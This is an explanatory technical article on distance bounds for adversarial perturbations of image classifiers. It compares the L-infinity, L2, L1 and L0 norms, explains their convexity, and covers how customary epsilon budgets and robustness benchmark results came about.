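# Distance bounds on adversarial perturbations and the role of convexity

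## What does it mean to keep an attack within distance epsilon?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, intended to make a machine-learning classifier misclassify it. Most research on the subject concerns images, where "small" usually means that the altered image stays within a fixed distance ε (epsilon) of the original.

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a finite set, such as "cat" or "dog". An image input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. A grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide has h × w numbers, and a colour image has three times as many because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, is a list of 784 numbers. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability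 for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. Here f(x) means the network's output probabilities, though the literature also uses it for the predicted label, as in f(x) ≠ y. The most common loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the network until the average loss on known examples is low.

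Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that networks with good test results misclassify images that people can hardly tell from correctly classified ones, and named such images adversarial examples. They altered photographs until AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled them all "ostrich"; the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations of about 0.06, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. An attacker therefore has to search for a perturbation, which is an optimisation problem.

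### The attack problem

Let x be an image with correct label y, and let d(x', x) be some measure of the distance between an altered image x' and x. The attacker tries to

maximise ℓ(f(x'), y) over x', subject to d(x', x) ≤ ε.

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) starts from the attacker's problem of maximizing the classifier's loss while staying within distance epsilon of the original input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes this problem part of training, where the defender looks for network parameters that keep the maximum loss small on average. The definition has hardly changed since, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) states it in the same form.

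The loss is a stand-in for the error that the attacker wants. With two labels, the wrong label has the higher probability exactly when the cross-entropy loss is above 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). With three labels, a higher loss doesn't always mean an error. If the first label is correct, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give a loss of 1.08 and no error, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a smaller loss, 0.80, and an error.

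A small ε can permit a large loss. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can choose the harmful direction for each one, based on its weight, so that the small effects add up. The total can shift by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, a formula that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also derives. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, each pixel contributes 0.005 on average, for a total shift of 3.92. If the total is the logarithm of the odds for the correct label, the attack can lower the classifier's confidence in that label from 95% to 27%.

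Deep networks have no formula for the maximum loss an attack can cause within distance epsilon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that computing this maximum exactly is usually intractable, so attack programs approximate it, mostly by following the gradient of the loss in small steps. The approximation can miss successful attacks, so a failed attack is weak evidence that none exists.

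### Why the attacker needs a limit

Without the condition d(x', x) ≤ ε, the problem becomes trivial. The attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and keep the label "cat". The classifier correctly outputs "dog", but the loss is high because the label is still "cat". Any classifier that returns at least two different labels would fail this test on every image, so the test would not distinguish good classifiers from bad ones.

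The attack problem assigns x' the label y of the original input x, without labeling x' again. This is valid only if x' still shows what x showed. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) include this assumption in their definition, under which an image close to x should have the same true label as x. Carlini and colleagues likewise justify the bound by assuming that small changes under the chosen distance don't change the true class. The assumption depends on both d and ε, and a poor choice of either can make it false.

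### The admissible set

The admissible set of an image x contains every x' that satisfies the bound:

A(x, ε) = { x' : d(x', x) ≤ ε }.

A two-pixel image can be drawn as a point in the plane, with the first pixel on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. Let x = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1. If distance is the largest change to any one pixel (L∞), each pixel may range independently from 0.4 to 0.6, so the admissible set is a square with sides of 0.2. If distance is measured in a straight line (L2), the admissible set is a disc of radius 0.1. The corner (0.6, 0.6) is in the square but not the disc, because its straight-line distance from the centre is about 0.14.

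Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which trims the set near the edge of that range. Around (0.95, 0.5), the square loses the part beyond 1 and becomes a rectangle whose first coordinate runs from 0.85 to 1. Definitions of the set differ on whether to include this condition. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses "admissible set" for perturbations that satisfy a limit on the sum of all changes, a cap on the change to each value, and the pixel range. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines its set by the size of the perturbation alone.

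A perturbation belongs to the set if it stays within distance ε, however useful it is to the attacker. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) explicitly distinguishes feasible perturbations from those an attack program would select. A slight, harmless brightening of the whole picture is as admissible as the most damaging perturbation in the set. Raising ε only adds perturbations to the set, so it can never lower the maximum loss the attacker can achieve.

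### What the bound leaves open

A distance bound specifies only one part of a threat model, which is what the attacker may change. The other two parts are what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues call these three parts capabilities, knowledge and goals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same division.

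Two attackers with the same ε have the same admissible set, but their chances of success can be very different. One may have the network's full parameters and want it to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, while the other has no access to the network, cannot even send it test images, and will accept any wrong label. Knowledge affects which point of the set an attacker finds, and the goal affects which points count as a success. Mądry and colleagues can therefore speak of a guarantee that if the loss is low at every point of the set, no attacker confined to the set succeeds, however much that attacker knows. The guarantee does not cover points outside the set.

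Real attackers may not be confined to distance epsilon. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) place attackers on a scale, from those who can make only changes no human could detect, through those who must preserve the content, to those who can use any input. Their example of a content-preserving attack is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. The pirate crops the picture or films a television screen, which changes the pixel values greatly, but viewers do not mind. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most defences against small perturbations address toy games that are not motivated by any particular security concern.

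Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly. They defend the bounds by arguing that a precise bound makes claims testable, and that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They don't prove the second claim, but it is plausible when a realistic attacker could also make those small changes. However, a classifier that passes the test at ε may still fail against an attacker who isn't limited to changes that small.

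### The smallest distance that causes an error

Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem the other way round. They required the error and minimised the distance:

minimise d(x', x) over x', subject to f(x') ≠ y.

Their own version of the problem required a particular wrong label and used the straight-line distance. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls attacks that seek the smallest successful perturbation minimum-norm attacks, and attacks within a given ε fixed-budget attacks. The minimum-norm problem is awkward for gradient methods because the condition f(x') ≠ y is not differentiable, as *AttackBench* (2024) notes. Liu and colleagues compromise between the two problems by minimising λ·d(x, x') minus a loss term, where the constant λ sets the weight of distance relative to the loss.

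Knowing the smallest distance at which a classifier errs on each image gives its robust accuracy at every ε, whereas one fixed-budget test gives it at a single ε. Let r(x) be this smallest distance for an image x. An adversarial example exists within ε exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. Suppose five images have smallest distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, where the 0 belongs to an image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. At ε = 0.03, the classifier withstands every attack on two of the five images, so its robust accuracy is 40%. At ε = 0.05, it is 20%.

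Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue from this that testing at a single ε is misleading. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved at least five places in the L2 ranking when ε differed from the benchmark's usual value. Their own curves can overstate robust accuracy, because the distance at which an attack program finds an error is never less than the true minimum.

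### Convex distances and convex sets

So far d could be almost anything. Four definitions say more about it.

A norm assigns a size ‖v‖ to every list of numbers v. The size is zero only when every number in v is zero, multiplying v by a number c multiplies the size by |c|, and ‖u + v‖ is never more than ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. A metric assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance is zero when the points coincide and positive otherwise, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter. Every norm yields a metric, d(x', x) = ‖x' − x‖, but many metrics do not come from a norm.

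A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The square and the disc above are convex; a ring is not. A function h is convex if its value at a point between a and b never exceeds the corresponding weighted average of h(a) and h(b):

h(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t·h(a) + (1 − t)·h(b), for every t from 0 to 1.

Take the distance of one pixel from 0.5, h(u) = |u − 0.5|, and the points 0.3 and 0.9. Their distances are 0.2 and 0.4, with an average of 0.3. The midpoint is 0.6, at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 ≤ 0.3 as the definition requires. (One check proves nothing in general, though a single failure would disprove convexity.)

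Call a distance convex if x' ↦ d(x', x) is a convex function for every fixed x. The admissible sets are then convex as well. If a and b both lie within ε of x, then

d(ta + (1 − t)b, x) ≤ t·d(a, x) + (1 − t)·d(b, x) ≤ tε + (1 − t)ε = ε,

so every point between them lies within ε too. The restriction to pixel values between 0 and 1 does no damage, because the overlap of two convex sets is convex.

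The converse is false, because a distance can be non-convex even when every admissible set is convex. For a single pixel, let d(x', x) = √|x' − x|. This is a metric because it is zero only for equal values, it is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, since √(p + q) ≤ √p + √q for non-negative p and q. It is not convex, because the points 0 and 1 have an average distance of 0.5 from x = 0, while their midpoint has a distance of √0.5, about 0.71. The condition √|x' − x| ≤ ε is equivalent to |x' − x| ≤ ε², so every admissible set is an interval and therefore convex. With ε = 0.3, the pixel may move by up to 0.09 in either direction.

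A function is quasiconvex if, for every level, the set of points where it stays below that level is convex. The square-root distance is not convex, but it has this weaker property. The attack problem depends on d only through the admissible set, so bounding the square-root distance by 0.3 gives exactly the same problem as bounding the plain difference |x' − x|, which is convex, by 0.09.

### Attacks from a generator

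An attacker can train a generator instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every image. Bose and colleagues train a function g(x, y, z) that takes an image x, its label y and random noise z, and returns an altered image. A randomised generator can return different altered images for the same x and y, while a deterministic one ignores z and always returns the same image. In Bose's blog post *Adversarial Example Games*, which shares the paper's title, the noise is a random choice among as many categories as there are labels, and each category may correspond to a wrong label that the attack targets.

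Bose and colleagues require d(g(x, y, z), x) ≤ ε for every x, y and z, so keeping within the bound on average is not enough. Suppose ε is 0.1 and x is a single pixel with value 0.5. A generator that returns 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability meets this requirement. A generator that returns 0.5 nine times in ten and 0.9 the tenth time has an average distance of 0.04, but it breaks the bound whenever it returns 0.9.

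Noise does not help the attacker against a fixed classifier. A randomised generator's expected loss is an average of losses at admissible points, which cannot exceed the largest of those losses, so a generator that always returns the highest-loss admissible point does at least as well. Randomness can help once the classifier adapts to the generator, which is the situation Bose and colleagues study. They prove that, under certain conditions, including a convex distance, the order of min and max does not affect the outcome of this contest.

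What changes to an image does a bound of ε allow under the distances researchers use, and do the changed images still show what the original showed? If an attacker's options depend only on the admissible sets, and those sets can be convex even when the distance is not, what does convexity of the distance add?

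## Which distances are used for images, and which are convex?

Most research on image attacks measures distance with L∞, L2, L1 or L0. All four depend only on v = x' − x, the list of changes to the individual values. L2 and L1 come from one formula,

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with p = 2 and p = 1, and L∞ is the limit of this formula as p grows. Every p from 1 upwards gives a norm, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the subject beyond the usual three. L0 shares the notation but is only a count.

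Suppose an image has four values and an attacker changes them by 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The L∞ distance is 0.3, the L2 distance about 0.33, the L1 distance 0.5 and the L0 distance 3.

### L∞: the largest change

‖v‖∞ = max(|v₁|, …, |vₙ|)

An L∞ bound limits how much each value in the image can change, but not how many values change. The set of allowed perturbations is a square for two values, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. A typical perturbation is faint noise over the whole picture, in which no single spot can stand out.

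Goodfellow and colleagues brought this bound into image attacks. They argued that because an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that in every value. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the loss responds to each value and moves each one by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss, which produces a corner of the hypercube. With ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

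L∞ is still the most common choice. Of the 30 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026, 22 were trained against L∞ perturbations alone, four against L2, two against L0, one against L1, and one against a combination of L1, L2 and L∞. Bose and colleagues also assume L∞.

### L2: the straight-line distance

‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²)

Squaring gives large changes disproportionate weight, so moving one value by 0.2 uses up as much of the bound as moving four values by 0.1 each. The admissible set is a disc for two values and a ball for three. The attacker can spread faint changes over the picture or make stronger ones in a small area. Carlini and Wagner point out that the distance can stay small even when many pixels change slightly.

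Szegedy and colleagues used L2 in the first attacks on deep image networks. They report distortion as the L2 length divided by √n, so readers have to multiply by √n before comparing their figures with L2 lengths in other papers. For MNIST, where n = 784, their distortion of about 0.06 corresponds to an L2 length of about 1.7.

L2 is usually the second distance tested, after L∞. Scionis and colleagues use a reference bound of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

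### L1: the sum of the changes

‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |vₙ|

An L1 bound limits the total change across all values. For two values, the allowed set is a diamond. Around (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, its corners are (0.6, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4). At each corner, only one value has changed, by the full 0.1. L1 attacks tend to find similar points, where a few values change a lot and most don't change at all.

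Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) observed in *EAD* that attacks at the time relied on L2 and L∞, although L1 was a standard tool for finding sparse solutions in other fields. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the attack loss, the L1 distance and the squared L2 distance. After each gradient step, it compares every value with the original. If the difference is no more than a constant β, it restores the original value, and otherwise it moves the value towards the original by β. On MNIST, nearly 99% of the images they computed for an undefended network also fooled a second network trained to resist attacks.

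An L1 bound allows concentrated changes but does not require them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 bound and also capped the change to each single value. They ran three attacks on six combinations of ordinary network and image collection. In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, and the largest change to any value fell by 80% in the median case. In one case, with an L1 bound of 4 and a cap of 2/255, the success rate rose from 97.4% to 98.3%. The cap can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations, so the uncapped attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Results were more mixed for networks with adversarial training.

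### L0: the number of changes

‖v‖₀ = the number of positions i where vᵢ ≠ 0

L0 counts how many values change, regardless of how much each one changes. With a bound of k, the attacker can set any k values to anything in the pixel range, which can produce scattered black, white or brightly coloured dots. If x has only two values and one may change, the admissible set is a cross formed by a horizontal and a vertical line through x.

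*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) limited the number of pixels an attack could change on MNIST. The program calculates how each pixel affects the probability of every label, picks the pair of pixels that most favours a chosen wrong label, changes both and repeats. It reached the chosen label in 97% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784.

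Changes to a colour image can be counted by pixel or by colour value. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so altering the red, green and blue values of one pixel is a single change. The program of Papernot and colleagues counts this as three changes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives a common CIFAR-10 bound in both units, as 120 pixels or 360 values.

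The L0 count changes only in whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner work around this by running their L2 attack, freezing the pixels that contribute least to the error, and running it again on the rest. Newer attacks target L0 more directly. One of them, σ-zero, appeared in 2025 and is the main attack in the L0 tests by Scionis and colleagues. Those tests are useful because the standard benchmarks have no L0 ranking.

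### Every norm is convex, and L0 is not

Let ‖·‖ be any norm, x the original image, a and b two altered images, and t a number from 0 to 1. Then

‖ta + (1 − t)b − x‖ = ‖t(a − x) + (1 − t)(b − x)‖

≤ ‖t(a − x)‖ + ‖(1 − t)(b − x)‖ = t‖a − x‖ + (1 − t)‖b − x‖.

The inequality is the triangle inequality, and the last step uses the scaling rule ‖cv‖ = |c|·‖v‖. The result is the definition of a convex distance, so L∞, L2 and L1 are all convex, and so are their admissible sets.

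L0, the number of changed values, is a metric but not a norm. It is symmetric, it is zero only for identical images, and it satisfies the triangle inequality because the sum of two changes cannot affect more positions than the total of their separate counts. It is not a norm because halving a change would have to halve its size, but the number of changed values stays the same.

Suppose an image has two values, originally (0, 0), and only one may change. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both admissible, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it differs from the original in both positions. The admissible points form a cross along the two axes, which isn't a convex set, so L0 can't be convex either. The plain difference could replace the square-root distance, but no convex distance can replace L0, because none could produce this set.

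The same two points show that exponents between 0 and 1 don't give convex distances either. With p = 2/3, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average has length about 1.41. Scionis and colleagues use this exponent in one of their L0 attacks in place of the count of nonzero entries.

L1 is the usual convex substitute for L0, and Chen and colleagues describe it that way. The L1 ball of radius 1 is the set of all perturbations whose L1 length is at most 1. It is the smallest convex set that contains every perturbation changing only one value by at most 1 in either direction. Because it is convex, the ball also contains perturbations that change every value slightly.

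Bose and colleagues write in a footnote that their results generalise to any distance, but their theorem on switching min and max assumes a convex one. As stated, the theorem covers the three norms but not L0.

### Conversions for a CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so n = 3,072. The same bound ε restricts changes to the image very differently under different norms. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the L∞ distance is 8/255, or about 0.031. The L2 distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and the L1 distance is 8/255 × 3,072, or about 96.

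An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half its range, or all 3,072 values to change by about 2.3/255 each. Alternatively, 254 values, about a twelfth of the image, can change by 8/255 each.

The table below applies this arithmetic to common CIFAR-10 budgets. The last two columns give the largest distances a perturbation within each budget can reach, if the original values leave enough room.

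| Budget | One value alone | All values equally | Largest L2 distance | Largest L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| L2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1 = 12 | 1 (full range) | 1/255 | 3.46 | 12 |
| L0 = 360 values | 1 (full range) | not possible | 19.0 | 360 |

Scionis and colleagues use an L1 bound of 12, while *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* gives 24 as the common value.

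General inequalities connect the norms:

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n·‖v‖∞ and ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √n·‖v‖₂.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses inequalities between norms to extend a proof about L2 perturbations to L∞ and L1, with an adjusted radius. The adjusted radius can be much smaller than the usual perturbation budget. For L∞, the L2 radius is divided by √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so a guarantee for every L2 perturbation up to 0.5 covers L∞ perturbations only up to 2.3/255, less than a third of the usual budget. The same guarantee covers L1 perturbations up to 0.5, compared with a usual budget of 12.

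Another option is to match the budgets. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) sets the L2 and L1 budgets to the lengths, in those norms, of a perturbation that changes all n values by ε. These lengths are ε√n and εn. At the usual ε of 8/255, they are 1.74 and 96, far above the usual 0.5 and 12. With matched budgets, the L1 ball contains the L2 ball, which contains the L∞ hypercube, so the L1 attacker can make any change the other two can. With the usual budgets, none of the three balls contains another.

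### Why robustness under one norm need not carry over

Since none of the balls contains another, each attacker has options that the others lack. Two simple classifiers show how much this can matter. Both compute a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 values, add a constant, and choose the correct label if the total is positive. Classifier A has weights of size 0.01 on all values, while classifier B has weights of size 1 on 12 values and ignores the rest. For a grey image with every value at 0.5, both totals are 0.5.

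An L∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower A's total by 8/255 × 30.72, about 0.96, which causes an error. The same attacker can lower B's total by only 8/255 × 12, about 0.38, so B remains correct. An L1 attacker with a budget of 12 gets the opposite result. Each unit of change lowers A's total by 0.01, so the whole budget lowers it by only 0.12 and A remains correct. Moving B's 12 important values by 0.5 each uses half the budget and lowers B's total by 6, which causes an error.

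Deep networks are not linear, but tests on them show similar differences. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a system for automated robustness testing, covers ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. On average, their robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several norms than under L∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case over those norms. In the profiles of individual models, those trained under L∞ were weakest against L1 attacks. A plausible reason is that L∞ training at 8/255 never includes images in which a few values have changed by half their range.

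The size of such a gap is hard to interpret without the budgets, because it depends on the ε chosen for each norm as well as on the norms themselves. Doubling the L1 budget from 12 to 24 can only lower a model's L1 accuracy, and no formula determines which L1 budget is as severe as 8/255 under L∞.

### Pixel range and rounding

Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 keeps a convex admissible set convex. Under an L∞ bound, a pixel value that was originally xᵢ can then range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε), independently of the others.

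The pixel range cuts much more from the L1 ball. With a budget of 12, each corner of the ball changes a single value by 12, which is impossible when values range from 0 to 1. The closest an attacker can get is to move 12 values across their full range. Shirian and colleagues can therefore treat the ordinary L1 attack as one with a cap of 1 on the change to each value. L0 limits only how many values change, so without the pixel range an attacker could set the chosen values to a million.

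In a stored image, each value must also be a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker may move a value by up to 8 levels either way, there are 17 choices for it, or 9 if it starts at 0 or 255. For a CIFAR-10 image whose values are all at least 8 levels from both 0 and 255, that makes 17³⁰⁷² allowed images, a number with 3,780 digits. This finite set isn't convex under any of the four distances, because levels 100 and 101 are both possible but 100.5 is not. Convexity is therefore strictly a property of the idealised problem in which pixel values are real numbers.

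Attack programs usually solve the idealised problem and round the answer. Carlini and Wagner do this, and if rounding makes the attack fail, they repair it by changing one value at a time. This search never failed in their tests. They note that rounding rarely matters for changes as large as 0.1, but it did matter for their much smaller changes. In one extreme case, they made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the last binary digit of the stored values.

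Whether a rounded image still satisfies the bound depends on the norm. Under L∞ with ε = 8/255, rounding to the nearest level never breaks the bound, because both ends of each value's allowed interval are levels. Under L1 with ε = 12, rounding can break it. This bound allows 3,060 changes of one level, and the image has 3,072 values. If an attacker spreads the full 12 evenly, each value changes by slightly less than one level. Rounding makes each change a full level, which raises the total to 12.05.

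### Unions of norm balls

Some tests let the attacker choose between norms, such as L∞ and L1. The admissible set is then a union, so an altered image is admissible if it satisfies at least one of the bounds.

Such a union is generally not convex. Take two values, an L∞ budget of 0.1 and an L1 budget of 0.15. The change (0.1, 0.1) satisfies the L∞ bound, and (0.15, 0) satisfies the L1 bound. Their average is (0.125, 0.05). Its largest entry is 0.125 and its sum is 0.175, so it violates both. (If one ball contains the other, the union is just the larger ball and remains convex.)

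The same happens with budgets used in practice. *S2O* (2026), a paper on a training method for robust networks, includes tests under L∞ = 8/255, L2 = 1.5 and L1 = 12. Suppose one perturbation raises all 3,072 values by 8/255 and another raises 12 values from 0 to 1. Their average has distances of about 0.52 in L∞, 1.99 in L2 and 54 in L1, so it is outside all three balls.

A classifier's union accuracy is the share of images on which it withstands all the attacks. It can't exceed the lowest accuracy under a single norm, and can be much lower. Suppose that, out of ten images, an L∞ attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 and an L1 attack succeeds on images 3 to 7. The separate accuracies are 60% and 50%, but the union accuracy is 30%.

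The perturbations that satisfy both bounds form an intersection of convex sets, which is also convex. For example, the capped L1 attack of Shirian and colleagues combines an L1 budget with an L∞ cap. Similarly, the larger of two convex functions is always convex, but the smaller usually isn't.

The table below treats pixel values as real numbers.

| Distance or bound | Admissible set for two values | Convex? | Typical use |
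|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | square | yes | faint changes to every value; the most common test |
| L2 | disc | yes | total strength of a change; the usual second test |
| L1 | diamond | yes | few large changes or many small ones; convex substitute for L0 |
| L0 | cross, if one change is permitted | no | arbitrary changes to a few values or pixels |
| L1 and L∞ together | diamond with its corners cut off | yes | L1 attacks without large changes to single values |
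| L1 or L∞, at the attacker's choice | square and diamond overlaid | generally not | tests of robustness to several norms |

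## How is epsilon chosen, and does the image still show the same thing?

Most papers on adversarial images take ε from earlier papers. The customary L∞ values are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the customary L2 value for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A good ε would be large enough to make the test demanding but small enough that every image within ε of the original still shows the same thing. Of these four values, only the one for MNIST is close to a value that an early paper defended on such grounds.

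### Where the customary values come from

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues argued for an epsilon of 0.25. They point out in a footnote that the digits are almost binary, because each pixel means either "ink" or "no ink". They conclude that a classifier should cope with perturbations within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction, and add that people read such images without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues then trained and tested at 0.3 without explaining the increase, and Bose and colleagues also use 0.3.

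The footnote's argument applies to any ε below 0.5, not only 0.25. In a purely black-and-white digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 leaves blank pixels at 0.25 or less and inked pixels at 0.75 or more, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original. The same argument supports 0.3, but it would also support 0.45, where ink and background may differ by only 0.1.

The test becomes meaningless when ε is 0.5 or more. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common labels it can be right for at most a tenth of the images. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but they had tested only with the fast gradient sign method, which evidently did not find the grey image.

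For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They wrote that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, but did not derive 8 from any measurement of perception. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the two values of ε are not directly comparable.

Later work has mostly kept 8/255 because earlier work used it. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives this reason for using 8/255 on most of its image collections. For TissueMNIST, a collection of greyscale images, it lowers ε to 3/255 so that the perturbations stay imperceptible and do not change the true label.

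For ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the scale of the network they attacked. They based this value on the precision of stored images. That argument does not cover the customary 4/255, which is four such steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 4/255 from the public ranking whose results it compiles. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that other researchers had already trained at that value.

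By 2019, an L2 budget of 0.5 was conventional for CIFAR-10. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) called it the "relatively standard benchmark" and scaled it for other datasets roughly in proportion to √n, where n is the number of values in an image. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the budget grows by a factor of 7, to 3.5. The paper uses 3.5 for a subset of ImageNet and 3 for the full dataset.

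This scaling keeps the change per value constant for an attacker who spreads the budget evenly. Under L∞, the change per value stays constant if ε does, yet the customary budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two conventions don't follow a common rule. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* also found that a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results for image generation. The paper leaves a more direct way of setting ε to future research.

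### The best results at these values

The RobustBench website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Bunzel compiled RobustBench's results for 186 networks in 2026. The table shows the most robust network for each customary value of epsilon. RobustBench has no MNIST ranking, so the first row gives the results Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for their own network under the strongest attack they tried.

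| Images and distance | ε | Basis of the value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.3 | near the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues argued for | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | choice of Mądry and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | convention | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | convention | 78.80% | 62.12% |

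The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best network in late 2020 reached 65.87%, and the best result rose by less than ten points by 2024, the year of the newest network in Bunzel's compilation. Under L2, the best result rose from 80.53% to 87.28% over the same period.

Recent papers disagree about which network leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as the leader in Bunzel's compilation. *Auto-ART* calls a network with 70.69% state of the art, although that is almost five points below Bunzel's best figure. For ImageNet, Reznik and colleagues list a network with 62.3%, slightly above the 62.12% in the table. The 62.3% comes from a sample of 1,000 images, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is not evidence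 that the network is better.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, which is 5.9 and 12.2 points higher than the most robust networks under L∞. Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a related architecture. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞ and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

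### 8/255, 8/256 and 0.031

A stored pixel value has 256 levels, with 255 steps between them. If a program divides the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, eight steps equal 8/255, or about 0.03137. Bose and colleagues used 8/256, or 0.03125, for CIFAR-10. They told their reviewers that this budget was identical to the one in the public challenge of Mądry and colleagues, because the range from 0 to 255 includes zero.

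Pixel values have 256 levels, including zero, but a budget measures the 255 steps between them. The two budgets would be identical only if the program divided pixel values by 256, which would make white 0.996 instead of 1.

The error is tiny and disadvantages the attacker. Bose and colleagues used an ε 0.4% below the standard. Their attack raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 12.9% to 21.6%. If this increase of 8.7 points is proportional to ε, the standard ε would have added about another 0.03 points.

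The difference grows when the altered image must use whole levels, each 1/255. Eight levels exceed 0.03125, so an attacker who respects that limit can use only seven, an eighth less than intended. A limit of 0.031, about 7.9 levels, also allows only seven. RobustBench flagged six entries in its late-2020 ranking for using 0.031, and *Auto-ART* still writes 0.031 for 8/255 in 2026.

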